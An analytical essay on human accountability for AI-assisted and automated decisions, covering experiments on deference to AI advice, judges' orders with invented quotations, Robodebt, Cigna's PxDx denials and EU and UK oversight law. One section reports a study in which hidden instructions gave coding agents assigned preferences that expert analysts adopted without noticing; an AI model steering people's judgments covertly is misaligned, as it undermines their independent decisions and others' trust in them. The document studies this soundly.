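A lawyer who can't find a case to support her argument should tell the court or drop the argument. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit they have no answer. In five online experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. All of them could decline to answer, and some could also ask a language model. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it could not count as sensible delegation.

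In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
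| 3: same, with reminders of the payments | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Across the groups with no money at stake in the last three experiments, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. The people who declined to answer account for little of that gap, because even if all of them had rated their confidence at zero, those without AI who did answer would have averaged only about 36.

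When money was at stake, participants asked the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment), and those who had AI gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this with the experiment in which accountable students showed less automation bias. But even with the payments, people were still far less cautious than they were without AI.

The payments also show why a penalty can fail. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer expects to gain 5 cents by giving it. Based on the reported shares of right, wrong and withheld answers, people with AI in the second experiment lost about 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about 1 cent. They would have done better by declining every question, but they didn't realize it.

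Marcoccia and colleagues put only ten cents at stake, and they say that larger or reputational stakes might close more of the gap. Their AI was also nearly always wrong, which is unusual. People may be slower to trust an AI on a subject they know well, but a lawyer with a deadline has more reason to want an answer than a film fan does.

### Two federal judges

Rule 11 binds the people who file documents, not judges. In the summer of 2025, lawyers found serious errors in orders from two federal judges. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

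Both judges withdrew their orders. Wingate at first blamed clerical errors. They gave a fuller explanation in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask them about AI. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each said his order had gone out before the usual review.

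The opposing lawyers did the checking that the judges' own offices had not done. The judges answered publicly for their staff, but to a senator who could embarrass them but not discipline them. Neals put his policy on AI into writing. Wingate required a second, independent review of drafts, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. These fixes are sensible because they make someone open each case before the judge signs.

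Judges signed drafts by their clerks long before AI, and people don't consider an order invalid just because a clerk wrote it. A judge can ask a clerk where a quotation came from and usually get an honest answer, if the clerk has read the decision. If the clerk took the quotation from a chatbot without checking it, the clerk can tell the judge only that the chatbot supplied it.

Mississippi's lawyers had an obvious reason to read the order closely, and it is easy to prove that people and quotations were invented. Most of what professionals write to defend a decision cannot be checked like this, because it concerns choices that a competent person could make either way.

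### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied choices of this kind in an experiment described in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) and, in more detail, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty professionals who use statistics to estimate cause and effect analysed data from an invented farming cooperative with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme raised productivity and recommend whether to extend or end it.

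The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. Two of these were whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and whether to weight all farms equally or count large producers more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option and to switch if the data clearly supported the other. No participant guessed that the agent's preference had been assigned.

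The main comparison is therefore between people whose agents favoured opposite options, as decided by a coin flip. On the four analytical choices, participants chose their agent's option 86% of the time. People who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time by chance. Assuming that nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the 86% consists of 72% who would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way, and 14% who agreed with the agent by chance.

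When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers correctly predicted 82% of recommendations using only the options the agents had favoured on those choices, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

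According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A client might reasonably prefer an analysis done with AI, even if chance decided part of it.

The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and people may defer less in a field they know. Almost a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Ordinary agents are not told to take a side, but they still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs.

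### Whether leaving out the AI makes an explanation false

When the analysts later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

An analyst who writes that she used yield per hectare because farmland is scarce may be giving a good reason that she sincerely believes. The AI agent made honest arguments, and if they persuaded her, the reason is now hers too. People who learned a method from a teacher don't name the teacher each time they use it. Her explanation can be a true answer to the question "why is this choice defensible?"

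Her explanation is a poor answer to "how did you come to choose this?" because it leaves out the main cause of her choice and the fact that she heard the case for only one side. If the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have chosen yield per dollar and defended that instead. It would be unfair to call this lying. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, unlike the pilots who recalled instrument readings that had never appeared. The researchers can't say how many participants were persuaded and how many just went along.

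The omission matters most to readers who take the explanation as evidence of independent judgment. When two analysts reach the same conclusion separately, their agreement normally makes it more credible, but it may add almost nothing if both used the same agent with the same built-in preferences. KIberblick reports the researchers' conclusion that a signature on a recommendation has become weaker evidence that the signer judged the matter independently. Requiring people to disclose that they used AI would help a little, but it would not reveal which choices the AI had made.

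### Defending reasons under questioning

Written justifications did not show which analysts had weighed both options, and a phrase like "flight risk," which Kentucky judges gave for overriding bail advice, would not show whether a judge had done so either. A manager might find out by asking about the rejected option, for example how the estimate would have changed if the analyst had measured yield per dollar, or why a competent colleague might have preferred that measure. Many participants would probably have struggled to answer, because on 39% of the choices they neither took a position of their own nor asked about alternatives, and the agent seldom presented the case for the other option unprompted.

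Expecting such questions might have made the analysts deliberate more, but the Anthropic study didn't test this. Tetlock's experiments give the idea some support, since people thought in more complex ways when they expected to justify themselves to someone whose views they didn't know. His participants, however, had to prepare their own answers. An analyst could put a manager's written questions to the agent and send back its replies without thinking about the matter, so the manager would have to ask the questions in conversation.

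Being able to answer for reasons an AI supplied also takes work that looks unproductive at the time. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a large US company's data-science test for job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced. They finished less of the test, so an employer who counted completed tasks would have rated them lower.

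In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with an AI's advice less often when they said they had used the evidence (50% of the time) than when they said they had not (64%). Those who had not used it relied most often on the AI's explanation, and on their own knowledge only 27% of the time. The evidence may not have caused the disagreement, since people may turn to it because they already doubt the advice. Still, someone who has read only the AI's explanation has nothing else to draw on if someone challenges it.

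In *AI advice and expert judgment*, the statistician Stephen Turner (2026) sets himself a standard that also fits lawyers and loan officers. Before he puts his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make this easier by asking for the user's view first or by giving the best argument for each option. An agent that argued both sides would leave the choice to the analyst, but it would also give her a ready-made defence of whichever option she picked.

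## Benefit debts and insurance claims decided largely by algorithm

When an algorithm largely decides a case, staff may do little more than send out the result, whereas an analyst advised by an AI agent can reject the advice. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, charged people on benefits with debts that officials usually had not examined. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to refuse claims in batches under doctors' signatures. Both systems relied on simple, fixed rules, so nobody involved could claim that they were too complicated to understand.

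### How Robodebt produced false debts

People on Australian benefits had to report their wages every fortnight, and the more they earned, the less they received. The tax office had its own record of their wages, but the Department of Human Services used only the total for each year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided this total by 26 and assumed that the person had earned the average every fortnight. If someone had reported less than the average while on benefits, the department asked them to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded some of the benefit back if they couldn't.

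Suppose a shop assistant earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Wages she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Wages after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
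| Benefit she received | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged wages | – | $50 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. In fact she owes nothing. The tax office's total and her reports are both right, and the mistake comes entirely from spreading her wages over months when she had none.

Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people claim benefits because their work is irregular or has just ended, so the method was least reliable for the people the department used it on.

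Before the scheme, compliance officers generally looked into a mismatch themselves and could get pay records from the employer. Under the scheme, the department left this work to recipients. Since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, some recipients had to look for payslips from jobs they had left five years earlier. A recipient who never saw the letter because she had moved house would end up with the same debt as one who had hidden her wages.

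This reversed accountability, because the recipient had to explain herself to the department. An employee who answered her call could describe the averaging but couldn't say why anyone suspected her in particular, because nobody had looked at her case.

The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. According to InQld (2023), the government had expected the scheme to save $4.7 billion, but it saved $406 million and cost $971 million.

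### What happened to the objections

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that the proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The proposal was one of 51 on social services for that year's budget, which may have made the omission harder to spot.

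By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department to warn that the scheme was billing people for money they did not owe. The department had paused the scheme in January to fix problems with how it ran, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began an inquiry.

The Ombudsman was independent and entitled to ask about the reasons for the scheme, so its oversight should have made officials accountable. But it depended on officials for information. They gave it the 2014 advice along with new advice from 2017 that supported the scheme. The royal commission found that the 2017 advice was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. Officials also falsely told the Ombudsman that the scheme had changed since 2014, and withheld the instructions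 behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that this was untrue.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed. After that, anyone who objected had to argue against an independent watchdog as well as the department. In 2018 the department's head raised concerns about the scheme's legality with its chief lawyer. The scheme still continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found fault with it. The government announced that November that it would stop relying on averages alone, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator.

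An official taskforce later blamed some public servants' "dogged pursuit to deliver on a government priority" (quoted in The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report*, 2024). Like some of Tetlock's participants, the officials knew what their audience wanted. They answered to superiors and ministers who wanted the savings, while the people with the debts had little power over the officials.

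### Sanctions and compensation

The royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal," a phrase the prime minister quoted in his statement that day (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It held senior people responsible and, in a sealed chapter, referred six of them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

The taskforce found in 2024 that twelve current and former public servants had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named only two. According to SBS, Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, committed 12 breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, committed 13. The code allows no penalty against people who have left the public service, so former officials faced no sanction beyond the finding itself.

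In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in 2015 and later became prime minister.

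The investigation led to no referrals for prosecution. Its findings had to be proved only on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not hear key admissions people made to the commission. The investigation worked well for obtaining explanations, but some of the most useful could not support a criminal penalty.

Taxpayers paid for the settlements. The first, in 2020, consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts, and The New Daily put it at $1.2 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle an appeal based partly on what the royal commission had uncovered.

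### How Cigna refused claims in batches

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a nurse would normally screen the claim first, and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, would decide. This process could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay claims for inexpensive tests.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna's PxDx system changed this. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, and his team at Cigna listed tests and treatments and the illnesses for which the company would accept each one. Software compared the codes on a claim with the list. If the codes did not match, it marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, who could sign a whole batch electronically. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor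 said.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

One of her refusals concerned Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who had a $350 blood test because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. Cigna wrote that the test was not medically necessary, and when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

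Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. Suppose Cigna refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and patients appeal 5% of both the wrongful and the correct refusals. If every justified appeal succeeds, Cigna corrects 10 mistakes and leaves 190. A manager who counted only successful appeals would put the error rate at 1% when it was 20%.

The managers did know roughly how many claims a new rule would block. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated in a presentation that the change would block more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience," and it then added the test.

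### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors refused claims without examining them. After a congressional committee and several regulators began asking questions, Cigna also argued that its refusals affected payment, not care, since the patients had already had their tests (ProPublica, second report, that May).

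Cigna's lawyers gave a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document that sets out both sides' positions. They said that medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. They called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but did not offer another. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm," though it admitted using the process to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

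Muney told ProPublica that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed the PxDx refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the account from Cigna's lawyers. Even if the lawyers are right, the doctors were reading codes rather than patients' records.

There is a reasonable case for using software this way. If a policy covers a test only for certain illnesses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor has little to add, and software will apply the policy more consistently than a tired person. Muney also argued that the system stopped unnecessary and even harmful care, and that manual review would require many more doctors. But "not medically necessary" above a doctor's signature reads as a judgement about the patient. A letter saying that the codes did not match would have been more honest and more useful, because the patient's own doctor could have checked whether the code was wrong.

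Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors had kept this promise by using PxDx. The court held that this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button."

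At that stage the court had to take the patients' allegations as true, so it did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. It dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not pointed to plan terms that covered their treatment. It also found that PxDx had not been used to process the insurance claims of three of the six patients. In the surviving claims, the patients allege that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and broke California's unfair competition law.

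By August 2026, two patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to ask to represent everyone whom PxDx had affected. The court had set the trial for November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

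### Whether nobody was responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behavior only if they could predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict. Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. Society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody answers for some of the harm they do.

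Neither Robodebt nor PxDx fits this argument. Their rules did not change by themselves, and people in both organisations knew enough to foresee harm and had enough control to prevent it. A few minutes with a calculator would have exposed the problem with Robodebt's averaging, and lawyers had warned about it before the scheme began. Cigna's managers had estimated how many nerve tests they would refuse.

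Both cases did leave decisions partly unexplained. A patient who asks why Cigna judged his test unnecessary may find that no one made that judgement. The company can explain its list and the doctor can explain signing a batch of denials, but neither explanation shows that anyone assessed his case.

Robodebt also shows how hard it can be to prove who was responsible when knowledge is spread across two departments. The anti-corruption investigators questioned more than 40 witnesses about events up to ten years old, but found that only two of the six people investigated had acted corruptly. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and it would also have arisen in a scheme run entirely on paper.

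A learning system would make Matthias's argument more persuasive. If Cigna replaced its list with a model trained on past refusals, its managers might be unable to say why the model had refused a particular blood test. They could still have independent doctors review a sample of refusals to find out how often the model was wrong. If they kept using it after that, or never checked, they could hardly claim that its mistakes were beyond their knowledge. The philosopher Deborah Johnson similarly argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that any responsibility gap would result from people's choices about how to design and use machines, not from the technology itself.

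### The person whose name is on the letter

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that human operators in an automated system can absorb the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the Air France crash of 2009. Much of the attention afterward went to the pilots' errors, although the autopilot had suddenly disconnected and left them with a confusing situation.

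Cigna's medical directors may fit this role. Van Terheyden's letter named a doctor but none of the people who had designed or approved the process. ProPublica published the names of three medical directors with the number of claims they had refused. In experiments, people tend to excuse someone who had less control over a decision, but a patient can't tell from a signed letter how much control the signer had.

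The comparison with pilots is limited because the pilots had minutes to understand an emergency, while a medical director could have opened a file or refused to sign on any working day. A doctor who signs a medical judgement she has not made deserves some blame, much like the New York lawyer who signed a filing without reading the cases it cited.

How much blame a doctor deserves for clearing cases without opening the file depends partly on what would have happened to her if she had refused. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports on Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed files that nurses had prepared. In one file, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Day said her bosses told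 her to work faster or risk losing her job. Her complaint concerned the nurses' files, so it isn't direct evidence about PxDx, but it describes a workplace where doctors were held closely accountable for their speed, which gives a doctor a reason not to open the file.

The doctors' signatures may have protected Cigna at first. It had used PxDx for more than a decade before ProPublica's report, and a patient with a signed letter had little reason to suspect that the company had used a list to decide his claim. The patients later sued Cigna, and the congressional committee asked it for every memo on whether PxDx was legal.

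Robodebt fits Elish's account less well for staff. The inquiries focused on senior officials, and the public learned the names of department heads rather than of the people who answered the phones. The recipients had the least control and took most of the blame. The department treated an error in its own arithmetic as a sign that they had under-reported their wages, and the royal commission found that this made many of them feel like criminals. Elish was writing about people who operate a system, which the recipients did not, so applying her idea to them stretches it. Her idea still describes what happened better than a responsibility gap does, because there was plenty of blame and it went to the wrong people.

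### Answering for the process

People who design or approve an automated process can explain the process, even if they can't explain every decision it produces. They chose what the software compares, which human checks to remove, who has to prove a mistake, and whether to reward staff for speed or accuracy. Muney could say why he thought it fair to refuse a test without opening the file, but the doctor who signed the letter could not do the same for van Terheyden's case. On this view, when a rule replaces a person's decision, whoever adopted the rule takes on the duty to justify the outcome.

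In practice, each of those people can point to someone else. A former Cigna executive who helped conceive PxDx said that the company's lawyers had approved it. Australian officials could cite the Ombudsman. Nobody can personally check everything, so relying on an expert or a watchdog is often reasonable, but it doesn't excuse someone who has misled them. The corruption findings against Withnell and Wilson rest on their having misled people who were supposed to examine the scheme.

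Complaints about a system can also arrive years after it is built, when the managers responsible have left. Cigna developed its system more than a decade before patients sued, and the two department heads whom the taskforce named had already left their posts. A manager who expects to be gone when complaints arrive may feel very little accountability, whatever her formal duties, which is a reason to question her before the system starts.

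Holding managers responsible also does not by itself help the person with the debt or the bill. Someone still needs the time and authority to read the file, as the outside reviewer did for van Terheyden. If people reach such a reviewer only at the end of a long appeal, most mistakes will go uncorrected.

Managers could have found many of these mistakes cheaply. The Department of Human Services could have checked 500 of its proposed debts against payslips from employers before sending any letters. Cigna could have paid outside doctors to review 500 patients' records each year without telling the doctors PxDx's decisions. If managers had been required to publish the results, they would have had to fix the system or defend it in public, knowing how often it was wrong.

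## Laws that require a person to be meaningfully involved

Cigna's lawyers could argue that doctors who signed refusals in batches had met state rules requiring a doctor's review. Any law that requires only a human decision has this weakness, because an organisation can have someone sign decisions without considering them. Legislators, courts and regulators in the EU and the UK have tried to write rules that a signature alone won't satisfy.

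### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A person who has consented, or whose contract makes automation necessary, can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

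Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software refuses the baker's loan without anyone looking, the article applies, but if an officer glances at the score and then refuses him, the bank could argue that it doesn't. But LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that guidelines from EU data protection authorities suggest human intervention counts only if it is meaningful and more than a token gesture.

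In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

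Without this ruling, the woman could have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had not made the decision. The loan officer who can't say why the baker's risk was 12% is in the same position as this lender.

The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must draw on the score. It gives applicants someone to ask, but whoever they ask also needs records to answer. Ana Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not which model version or threshold produced a particular result.

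Fines for breaching Article 22 can be very large. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed some accounts permanently. The Dutch regulator fined Uber for this and for telling drivers too little about it. Uber has appealed.

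Uber must pay the fine, not any individual employee. The fine gives the company a reason to redesign its process, but individual reviewers will feel more accountable only if the company starts asking how they reached their decisions.

### The UK's rules since February 2026

When the UK left the EU, it kept Article 22 in the UK GDPR, its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It later replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026).

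Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data. The old rule banned solely automated decisions with significant effects, with a few exceptions, but the new one allows most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

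The law doesn't define "meaningful," although ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about which cases qualify. For now the most detailed account comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance updated in March 2026, lists what the person should do and be able to do:

- review the decision while there is still time to change it
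- have the authority and discretion to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. Helping to design the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

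When the ICO looked at recruitment, most employers told it that their software only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that they were making solely automated ones. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager whose software labels applicants red, amber or green. She looks carefully at the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A hiring process can therefore be solely automated for applicants the software rates poorly, even if a person carefully considers those it rates highly.

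These rules don't prohibit a manager from simply adopting a recommendation. The employer can either make the manager's review genuine or accept that the software decides and provide the safeguards. But as Huq notes, the safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. Under Article 22C, an applicant can demand human intervention if nobody considered them, but not if a manager considered them for five minutes using a badly wrong score. Employers also have a reason to exaggerate how much their managers do, because meaningful human involvement frees them from these duties.

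Simple systems may fall outside the rules. Under the ICO's draft guidance, software does not make a decision if it only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Robodebt applied a fixed formula, but it used each person's wage records to calculate a debt, so a lawyer could argue for or against treating its output as a decision.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses of Parliament, recommended a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It also criticised how freely technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find and prevent the risks. The committee wanted clearer and stronger rules on automated decisions, and it warned that the "mere presence" of a person was not enough. According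 to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee proposed that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### What officials must find out about the software

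Public bodies in the UK have further duties that apply whether or not a person was meaningfully involved. One comes from a case reported in 1977 about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to replace selective grammar schools with non-selective comprehensives. It had little time to choose pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

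Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself properly, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that an official who relies on AI should have to examine the system as well as the facts of the case. If software recommends refusing a claim, the authority should know whether the software suits that kind of claim and how reliable it is. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly says that a council using data from other departments or companies may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where its main inputs came from.

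The duty to inquire is fairly weak. Courts let an authority decide how much to inquire, and they step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. They won't intervene just because further inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is demanding enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens important rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the less rational it is for the authority not to know whether it is any good.

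Huq is proposing how courts should apply the duty, not reporting a ruling. Even if courts agree, a council could test its software thoroughly while its officials never open a file. A single test can also go out of date, as the AI's validation results did in the heart-sound experiment.

Other principles apply more directly to an official who just accepts what the software recommends. These include the rule that officials must not fetter or delegate their discretion, according to *AI and Public Law*, a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge (Sales, 2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an official who could choose among several outcomes but only says yes or no to an algorithm's recommendation. So automatically adopting a recommendation might make a public body's decision unlawful, even if the claimant gets every safeguard in the UK GDPR.

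Courts are not well placed to find out whether an official was meaningfully involved in a decision. As Sales explains, judges reviewing official decisions don't normally hear oral evidence, so nobody questions the official in person. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, although they must explain the relevant facts to the court candidly. Courts do resist reasons that officials come up with after the event, which is sensible given Tetlock's finding that people who have already taken a stand tend to defend it.

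### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

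Laws rarely name a psychological bias. Making people aware of it is only a partial remedy, since training on the bias reduced only commission errors in Skitka's simulator. The duty on developers may achieve more, for example if their systems display contrary evidence beside a recommendation.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Adding a second person made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment, but the paired students watched the same screen together. Separate checks might work better, especially if neither person knows what the other concluded.

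Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has moved the date to 2 December 2027 without changing the oversight duties. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is August 2028. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay has only given the EU more time.

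### Whether people can do the oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that these policies assume people can reliably do things that the evidence shows they can't, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong.

Green also argues that the policies make matters worse by giving false reassurance. A government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes, and then blame her when she misses one. He would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public could examine that evidence.

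Several experiments support the first part of his argument. Participants often followed the failing heart-sound AI, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges' results count against using the law to encourage more overrides.

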